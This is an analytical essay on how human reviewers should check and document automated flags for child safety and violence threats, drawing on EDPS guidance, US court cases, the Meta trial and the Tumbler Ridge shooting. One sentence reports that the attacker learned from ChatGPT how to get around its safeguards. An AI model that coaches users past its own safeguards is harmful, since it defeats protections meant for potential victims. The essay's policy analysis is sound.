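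*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is the fullest official discussion of what makes oversight work. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS has no power over commercial platforms and states that the paper isn't a legal interpretation. But the paper uses content moderation as an example of poor working conditions, describing reviewers who have seconds to judge flagged material and often no psychological support.

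According to the EDPS, a process is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly. SCHUFA created no such presumption. Under the EDPS's approach, a platform would presume that the detector decides in the case of the reviewer with a 94% confirmation rate, unless it had evidence that she checks the flags.

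The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from an earlier study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit her role. A button that rejects a flag meets only the first condition. In Poland, staff at job centres could override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had too little training and too much work, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A reviewer whose quality score falls whenever she disagrees with an auditor may be just as reluctant to reject a flag.

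The fourth condition can fail even when people know a result is doubtful. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income matching to demand repayments from welfare recipients. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review because managers set targets for how many to issue. More explanation would not have helped much, since the staff had little reason to use it.

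The EDPS's advice on explanations is hard to reconcile. It recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, but it also warns that explanations can give people false confidence and rarely reveal when a case is beyond the system's abilities. For the warning it cites, among other evidence, an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The advice makes sense only if reviewers have the time and information to test a rationale, and many do not.

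In a follow-up checklist, the EDPS (2026) says that processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights needs more formal and robust oversight, while lighter checks may be enough for other processing. By that standard, a child-safety flag that could lead to a police report would need much closer oversight than a spam flag. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU bodies, but the law firm DLA Piper also recommends it to companies.

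### What police need to know

In the United States, police first need to know whether anyone at the company looked at the file. When companies fill out a CyberTipline report, they are asked whether they viewed the entire contents of each file. The answer can determine whether an officer needs a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies acting on their own. If an employee has already opened a file, police can generally look at the same file without a warrant, because they are only repeating a private search. NCMEC faces similar limits, since a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it was a government body or agent. If software flagged the file and nobody at the company opened it, appeals courts disagree about what police may do:

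| Case | Appeals court | Could police open the file without a warrant? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | No | Conviction overturned |
| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | No | Conviction upheld, because police had acted in good faith |

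All four cases involved hash matches. The argument for the police is that somebody had already looked at the listed file, and a reliable match makes it almost certain that the new file shows the same thing, so an officer who opens it only confirms what the company already knew. The Sixth Circuit relied on this near-certainty in *Miller*, where the defendant hadn't challenged the reliability of the matching.

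The Ninth Circuit saw a large difference between knowing an image's category and seeing the image. Google had told NCMEC that Wilson's four files matched images of young children in sex acts, but the label did not describe the people or what was happening. The officer learned those details only by opening the files, then used his description to get a warrant for more of Wilson's data. The government also hadn't shown that the files Google's staff had viewed were exact duplicates of Wilson's. A California appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same search a year earlier.

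The Ninth Circuit has the stronger argument when the match comes from a perceptual hash, which can match files that aren't identical. Even with an exact match, the person who classified the original may have worked for another company and recorded only a two-character label. The other courts are right that the risk of opening an innocent file is very small, but an officer who opens a correctly matched file still learns more than he knew from the label.

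The reasoning in *Reddick* and *Miller* gives police much less help with classifiers. When a classifier flags a new photograph, nobody has viewed an earlier copy, so police can't use a high score to show that an officer who opens it is only repeating someone's search. A reviewer who opens the photograph can therefore matter legally even if she adds nothing to the software's classification. The reviewer who wrongly confirmed the flag on the father's medical photographs could truthfully have said that she had viewed them.

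The form asks whether the company viewed a file's entire contents, but not whether the reviewer understood what she saw. A reviewer who watches ten seconds of a 20-minute video has not viewed its entire contents, although those ten seconds may be enough to justify a report. Software that automatically enters "yes" for every confirmed flag could lead police to open material that nobody has seen. If the company leaves the answer blank, police may need a warrant for a file that a reviewer has already examined.

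The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*, which relays an investigation by the Guardian, says a warrant can take days or weeks, and evidence may disappear in that time. Automated reports also often lack the details police need to obtain one. The cause of a flag can be valuable evidence here, because it can give a judge far more to assess than a statement that the system detected abuse. An officer can tell the judge that a file matched an entry on a particular list, that a named company maintains the list, and that a person had viewed the listed image.

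Viewing more files might not require an enormous staff. Meta's platforms sent over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. At one file per report and 18 seconds per file, viewing them would take 13,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time for the quarter. Many reports contain several files or long videos, and a careful decision takes longer than 18 seconds, so the work could easily require several hundred people. Harm to the reviewers may be a bigger problem than staffing, because they would have to look at far more images of abuse.

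### Reports that police can't use

Viewing a file doesn't guarantee a useful report. In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the CyberTipline based on interviews with people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. Officers told them they received more reports than they could investigate and struggled to decide which to pursue first. Two reports could look alike even though one led to a child who was being abused and the other led nowhere. The researchers found that platforms often left out important information, and that technical and legal limits made it harder for NCMEC to sort reports.

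Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, made more specific complaints about Meta in February 2026, when she testified at the trial of New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against the company. She said she had written to Meta in 2023 because its reports lacked credibility with police. According to *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026), she testified that Meta kept sending viral images and memes. It also sent reports about hacked accounts that identified only the original owner, which led investigators to the wrong person. About two-thirds of the country's specialist police units declined Meta's tips at the time because of their poor quality.

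A reviewer could have prevented some of these problems more easily than others. She might have recognised a viral meme when she opened it and marked it as a meme on the form. But she couldn't tell from an image that someone had hacked the account that posted it. She would have needed the account's login history or a warning from the team that handles stolen accounts.

Investigators suspected that automation caused many of the useless tips, which some called "junk", but they did not prove it. The same faults could have come from hurried reviewers, a badly designed form or a policy of reporting everything. McNulty described a severe decline in the quality and quantity of reports in 2024, but said under cross-examination that NCMEC had seen improvement over the last two years or so. Both statements can be true if the decline came early in that period.

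Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child-safety policy, testified in March 2026 that federal reporting requirements explained why the company sometimes sent too many potentially useless tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). US law does encourage over-reporting, because it punishes companies that knowingly fail to report apparent child sexual abuse material but sets no penalty for reporting too much. This helps explain why Meta sends so many reports, but not why they contain so little information. The law leaves most of a report's contents to the company, as McNulty confirmed, so Meta was free to say that an image was a meme or that an account had been hacked.

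### Reporting and scanning in Europe

European law has set a clearer role for reviewers in one area. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary regulation that let messaging and email services voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse, despite the usual rules on confidential communications. A company could report a match with a known image without having a person check it first, but a person had to confirm the suspicion before the company reported a new image or suspected grooming.

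This fits the evidence on the two kinds of flag, since a hash match provides a good deal of information about a file, while a classifier's score does not settle the hard questions. But the regulation did not define what the reviewer had to check. A reviewer could comply by confirming a new image without recording how she judged the child's age or whether there might be an innocent explanation.

In 2024 the EU extended these rules until 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending them again to April 2028. Without an extension, voluntary scanning of private messages after April 3 2026 needs another legal basis. Other rules cover content that users store or post publicly. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting company that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the authorities promptly and provide all the relevant information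 it has. This leaves the company less choice than US law does. For example, a company that knew an account had been hacked would struggle to justify leaving that out.

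## What an explanation of a sensitive flag should contain

European and American law regulate what a platform tells users and the police, but barely regulate what its reviewers see on screen. In the tablets case, the reviewer may need only a marked phrase and the name of a rule. A flag for child safety or a threat of violence needs a fuller explanation, because a mistake can do far more harm. Whoever handles the case next will also rely on the reviewer's notes.

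Reviewers' mistakes suggest seven things to include, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the item's effect on people who judge content. "Inferred" means the item follows from known mistakes or related experiments, and "proposed" means the main support for it is a recommendation.

| Item | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the flag | Inferred | Hash matches and classifier scores leave the reviewer with different things to check |
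| Rule and its elements, tied to marked evidence | Tested on short posts | Tags made some professionals faster and crowd workers more accurate |
| How often flags at this score in this queue prove correct | Inferred | A raw score is easy to misread, and precision depends on the queue |
| Missing context | Inferred | The father's medical photographs and similar cases |
| Known weak spots of the detector | Proposed | François and colleagues want vendors to publish them |
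| What would reverse the verdict | Inferred | Arguments on both sides helped people when the AI was wrong |
| What a person viewed | Inferred | US police may need a warrant for a file that nobody opened |

The precision figure is easy to misuse. Suppose that 22% of flags at a certain score prove correct, and the reviewer then reads a message in which a man asks a child to keep a secret. That message probably helped produce the score, which the 22% already takes into account, so if she raises her estimate because of it, she may be counting it twice. She should adjust the 22% only for evidence that the detector didn't have or tends to misclassify.

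"What would reverse the verdict" can also mean either a fact that would make the flag wrong, such as a nurse's request for the photographs, or an edit that would bring the score below the threshold. The explanation needs a separate line for each, because the fact bears on whether the flag is justified and the edit bears on what triggered it.

### A flagged conversation

In an invented case from a gaming platform, a user whose account gives his age as 31 exchanges 140 messages in eleven days with a user who says she is 12. Most of the messages are about the game. On day 6 he gives her some game currency and asks her not to tell her mother. On day 11 he suggests that they talk on another app, and that evening the software flags his account.

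The most basic explanation would be a label and a score, such as "Child endangerment, 0.87". A reviewer given only this would start reading without knowing what to look for, and would need about six minutes to read the whole conversation, assuming ten words a message.

A language model might add, "The conversation shows a concerning pattern of trust-building and isolation consistent with grooming, in violation of our child-safety policy." This may well be true, but it would fit almost every flag in the queue, so it can't help the reviewer separate correct flags from mistaken ones. It doesn't point to any message she could check. It also assumes that one user is an adult and the other a child, which she has to establish first.

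A record that meets the specification could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the flag | Message-pattern detector, version 4, run on 30 days of his messages. No user complained. |
| Rule | Adults may not ask children for secrecy or private contact. |
| Adult and child | Stated ages 31 and 12, both unverified. On day 2 she mentions her primary-school teacher. |
| Secrecy | Day 6: he asks her not to tell her mother about the gift. |
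| Private contact | Day 11: he suggests another app. She does not answer. |
| Evidence against | Day 4: he uses her mother's first name, so he may know the family. |
| Past accuracy | Reviewers who judged 400 conversations with scores of 0.85 to 0.90 from this queue, without seeing the flag, found 88 violations (22%). |
| Missing context | Whether he is a relative, why the gift was secret, and what they said in voice chat. |
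| Weak spots | Often flags relatives and sports coaches. Less accurate outside English. |
| What would reverse the verdict | His name among the contacts her parents approved, together with an innocent reason for the secret. |
| What would lower the score | Without the message about the app, 0.52 (threshold 0.70). Without the one about the gift, 0.84. |
| What a person viewed | All 140 messages. Neither of two pictures, and none of his other conversations. |

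The score depends mostly on the message about the app, although the request for secrecy is stronger evidence of a violation. Children often suggest other apps to each other, so the detector probably flags many harmless chats. It may also miss a man who asks for secrecy but stays on the platform. This doesn't change the reviewer's verdict, but engineers could use it.

The record also shows her what to look up next. She checks the list of approved contacts and doesn't find him there. She then opens his other conversations and sees that he has asked two more children to keep secrets. She confirms the flag and adds both checks to the record. Being on the list wouldn't have cleared him by itself, because relatives and family friends abuse children too.

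A full record could sway a reviewer more than a score alone, so she should read the marked messages and reach a provisional verdict before she sees the rest. A record of about 200 words takes about 50 seconds to read, which is far too long for spam but acceptable for child safety. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports from the company in the first half of 2026. Reading such a record for each report would take about 1,760 hours, or roughly two people working full time for those six months. Rejected flags would add to that, and reading the conversations themselves would take much longer.

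### When the question is imminent danger

The gaming case depends on what has already happened in the conversation. When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die or to kill someone, the reviewer has to judge what may happen next and how soon.

A user who says he wants to die may not have broken any rule, so the record has to replace the elements of a rule with signs of danger, such as whether he is writing about himself, means it now, has mentioned a time and has anyone with him. It also needs the time of his last message, because even an excellent record may be useless if no one reads it until the next morning.

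Suppose two 16-year-olds each write at 11pm, "She won't be here tomorrow." One has spent an hour on a short story for school. The other has told the chatbot all week that her family would be better off without her, and sometimes writes about herself as "she". Software might score the two messages alike, and highlighting would mark the same words in both. The reviewer can tell them apart only by reading the surrounding conversation. If a user says the message is fiction, the record should list this under "evidence against" and note what supports it, such as earlier drafts, since anyone can say this.

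According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs suicidal users to professional help and OpenAI does not call the police, but trained reviewers examine threats to others and may refer them to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get a notice if software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what parents need to support the child, so it has to be separate from the reviewer's record and much shorter.

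OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact who could be alerted. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) lists misread distress and improper sharing of sensitive information as risks of such a feature. A reviewer can reduce the risk of misreading distress with better evidence, but the risk of improper sharing depends on whom she tells. A parent or friend may be part of the reason for the distress.

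When messages are flagged for violence, OpenAI's reviewers assess them alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. More serious cases are investigated further using structured criteria, and the company notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". One case has shown that the interpretation of this phrase matters a great deal.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

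According to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had then considered both banning the account and referring it to police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

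Accounts differ on the wording of the flag. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI described it as "furtherance of violent activities". *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one of the lawsuits against the company gives it as "gun violence activity and planning", and Claims Journal (2026) has "attack planning". If software assigned the label, the word "planning" shows only how the software sorted the conversations, however damning it sounds next to OpenAI's statement that it found no imminent planning. Someone still had to find out whether the conversations contained a plan.

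Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. According to The Next Web (2026), those who reviewed the account saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", but the company's leaders applied a higher threshold. The lawsuits claim that the public-relations side of the company, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations was not a factor. Bond quotes no one denying that investigators recommended a referral.

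OpenAI also weighed the harm of a referral, citing privacy and the distress of having police arrive unannounced, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* reports that at a meeting that summer about some ten cases, investigators pushed for far more than the usual 15 to 30 referrals a year, while the legal team argued for more privacy. One case concerned a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him either, and he has not committed any violence that employees know of.

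Nobody in these accounts seems to have misunderstood why the software flagged Van Rootselaar. The employees had read her descriptions of gun violence. They disagreed about what those descriptions showed about her intentions and how much proof a referral requires, so a better explanation of what triggered the flag would have helped them little.

A line in the explanation for missing context might have helped more. Police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns, and she had made a Roblox simulation of a shopping-mall massacre. OpenAI's reviewers had no access to the police records, and the police didn't know about the chats. When the police probably have the missing facts, reviewers may be unable to meet a rule that requires proof of imminence before anyone contacts the police.

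The record should also distinguish between a danger that someone has ruled out and one that never came up. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has loosened its criteria because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. If no target came up, the reviewer should write "Target: not mentioned" so that the next reader knows to keep looking. The next reader could mistake "no target" for a finding. O'Leary also writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The decision would change even though the conversations haven't, so the record should include which version of the criteria the reviewer applied.

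Looser criteria pick out more attackers but also more harmless people. Suppose that software flags 50,000 accounts in a year for violence, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. A rule that requires a stated target, weapon and date might pick out three of the ten and 20 harmless people. A looser rule might pick out eight of the ten and 800 harmless people. The police could then stop up to five more attackers, but they would also make 780 more needless visits, or 156 for each additional attacker picked out. A reviewer can't judge from one conversation whether that is worth it, so the company has to decide and tell her.

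OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). If the earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year is right and covers the same kind of case, the rate has risen at least 26-fold. Neither number shows how many referrals were justified. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* says that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would be most useful if it included the number of flagged accounts and what police found when they followed up.

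Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI discovered it only once police had named her. A reviewer who bans someone without a referral should therefore record what would reopen the case, such as a new account that seems to belong to the same person.

### Evidence and exposure

A reviewer who checks every element against the original sees more disturbing material than one who trusts a summary. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises three earlier experiments that altered pictures or video to spare reviewers. In the first, people who saw images in greyscale or blurred felt better and judged as well as before. In the second, reviewers could uncover parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced distress further. In the third, greyscale and blurring kept accuracy about the same on video, but people thought a cartoon filter softened unpleasant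 scenes the most.

Park and colleagues tried something similar with text. They had 80 people judge 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, in four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments with the target and the offensive words marked. A second saw the comments with the target covered, and a third saw versions in which GPT-4o had replaced the offensive words with milder ones. The last group saw comments with both changes and could click to see the original.

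The changes did not measurably protect participants. In every group, mood fell by about 8 to 11 points on a scale from −24 to 24 and fatigue rose, with no significant differences between groups. Yet 75% of those asked about the milder wording thought it had protected them. The participants were mostly in their twenties, only eleven had ever moderated, and each did a single session, so the study can't show how softened text affects moderators over months of work.

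The group with the full tool, which could reveal the original comments, found 71% of the hateful ones, compared with 62% in the group that saw the originals from the start. This difference could easily be chance. Half of the comments were harmless and accuracy was 79% in both groups, so the group with the full tool must have deleted about 13% of the harmless comments and the other group about 4%. If the difference is real, the tool made people more willing to delete comments but no more accurate. People with the full tool also took about 15 seconds per comment, compared with 11 in the other group.

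All three groups with altered text rated the hateful comments as less severe. That matters for a sensitive flag, because the reviewer often has to decide how serious a threat is as well as whether it breaks a rule. She can start with a neutral summary of the conversation and click to see the marked messages, but she has to read the exact words before she confirms anything.

The right filter for an image depends on what the reviewer has to judge. Greyscale would hide the redness that Google's reviewers looked for in the father's photographs, and heavy blurring can hide the signs of a person's age. The record should include which filter, if any, the reviewer used, because someone who saw only a blurred version can't honestly report having viewed the file's entire contents.

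### Privacy, illegal material and evasion

Reviewers could use the line for missing context as an excuse to search everything, as Google's staff searched the father's account. If the record identifies the missing fact, such as whether the man is an approved contact, the reviewer can look for that fact and stop. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user data and provides it through secure systems, which protects users from leaks, but reviewers still need guidance on how much to read.

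The record of a CSAM flag can't include the image itself. A reviewer can record the child's apparent age, her reasons for judging the image sexual, the file's hash and the label, but a colleague without permission to open the file has to take her description on trust. In at least a sample of cases, a second reviewer should therefore describe the child's age and the sexual content without having read the first description.

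Offenders could also use a good explanation to avoid the next flag. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards, according to the journalist who published some of the conversations. If the man on the gaming platform learned that his score would have been 0.52 without the message about the app, he would know what to leave out. The company can safely tell him which rule he broke and which facts would clear him, but it should keep the line about lowering the score internal unless a privacy law entitles him to it.

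Even inside the company, thousands of contractors may see such lines, and many leave within a year or two. A platform could describe weak spots to reviewers in general terms, such as "often flags sports coaches", and show the exact triggers only to a small team. But general terms are sometimes not enough. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* describes a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews in antisemitic posts. A reviewer who has never seen the emoji used this way needs that specific example, because "weak on coded language" wouldn't help her recognize it.

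### Documentation for detectors

A platform that buys its detector can describe the detector's weak spots in an explanation only if the vendor has measured them. In April 2026, François and colleagues proposed that vendors of child-safety detectors publish model cards, the short documents on intended use, performance and limits that are common elsewhere in AI. A card would give overall accuracy, as well as error rates for photographs, for AI-generated images, and for people of different skin tones, genders, ages and regions.

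It would also disclose how the detector works. Some classifiers for new abuse images learn from confirmed CSAM. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, so that engineers don't have to handle illegal pictures. This second kind can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. François and colleagues write that a safety engineer typically can't find out which kind a vendor sells, in a market with fewer than five commercial products. A reviewer would want to know too, because a low score on a picture without a visible face means very little if the detector estimates age from faces.

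The same proposal covers text. For grooming, buyers should learn whether a model was trained on real or invented conversations and how it handles several languages. For self-harm, they should learn how it distinguishes talking about self-harm from promoting it. OpenAI's card for its image classifier has since provided part of the information proposed for images.

Publishing a classifier's weaknesses carries some risk, since an offender who reads that nobody has tested it on video may switch to video. But he could find that gap by trying video anyway, and a platform that doesn't know about the gap won't build anything to cover it. Error rates for broad groups seem worth publishing, but not lists of trigger phrases.

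Past accuracy depends on the queue, so even a perfect card can't supply that line of the explanation. The platform has to measure this accuracy and repeat the measurement when it changes the threshold.

### A test with wrong causes

A platform can test its explanations by planting flags whose cause is known and unrelated to any rule. Staff write 40 non-graphic conversations, and engineers build eight crude detectors that each react to one harmless thing, such as a birthday or a bus timetable. In one conversation, a man wishes a girl a happy birthday and later asks her to keep their chats secret. The birthday detector correctly flags the conversation, but it reacts to the greeting rather than the request for secrecy. In another, two cousins plan a party, and the conversation is flagged even though nothing in it breaks a rule.

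The platform mixes these conversations into the training queue, where no verdict can affect a real account or lead to a CyberTipline report. Reviewers know that some items are tests but not which ones. For each conversation, software randomly picks one of three displays: a bare score, a fluent rationale that cites the request for secrecy or some other suspicious message, or the full record with the results of the edits.

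After giving her verdict, the reviewer answers two questions. For the ground, she names the rule and marks the messages that break it, or says that none do. For the cause, she picks one of six messages or answers "I can't tell". If she has seen only a score, "I can't tell" is the right answer. If she confidently picks the request for secrecy, she has mistaken the ground for the cause. More people would probably make that mistake after reading the fluent rationale.

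With the full record, the reviewer can copy the cause from the line about lowering the score, so a correct answer shows only that she read it. She therefore also predicts which of two new conversations the same detector will flag. One has a birthday and no request for secrecy, and the other has the request and no birthday.

The platform needs about 170 answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 40% to 55%. In practice it needs more, because one reviewer's answers tend to resemble each other. Thirty reviewers with 40 conversations each would supply 400 answers per display. If the full record improves reviewers' predictions but not their verdicts, the lines about the cause should go to the engineers and the people who handle complaints, since reviewers in the daily queue don't need them.
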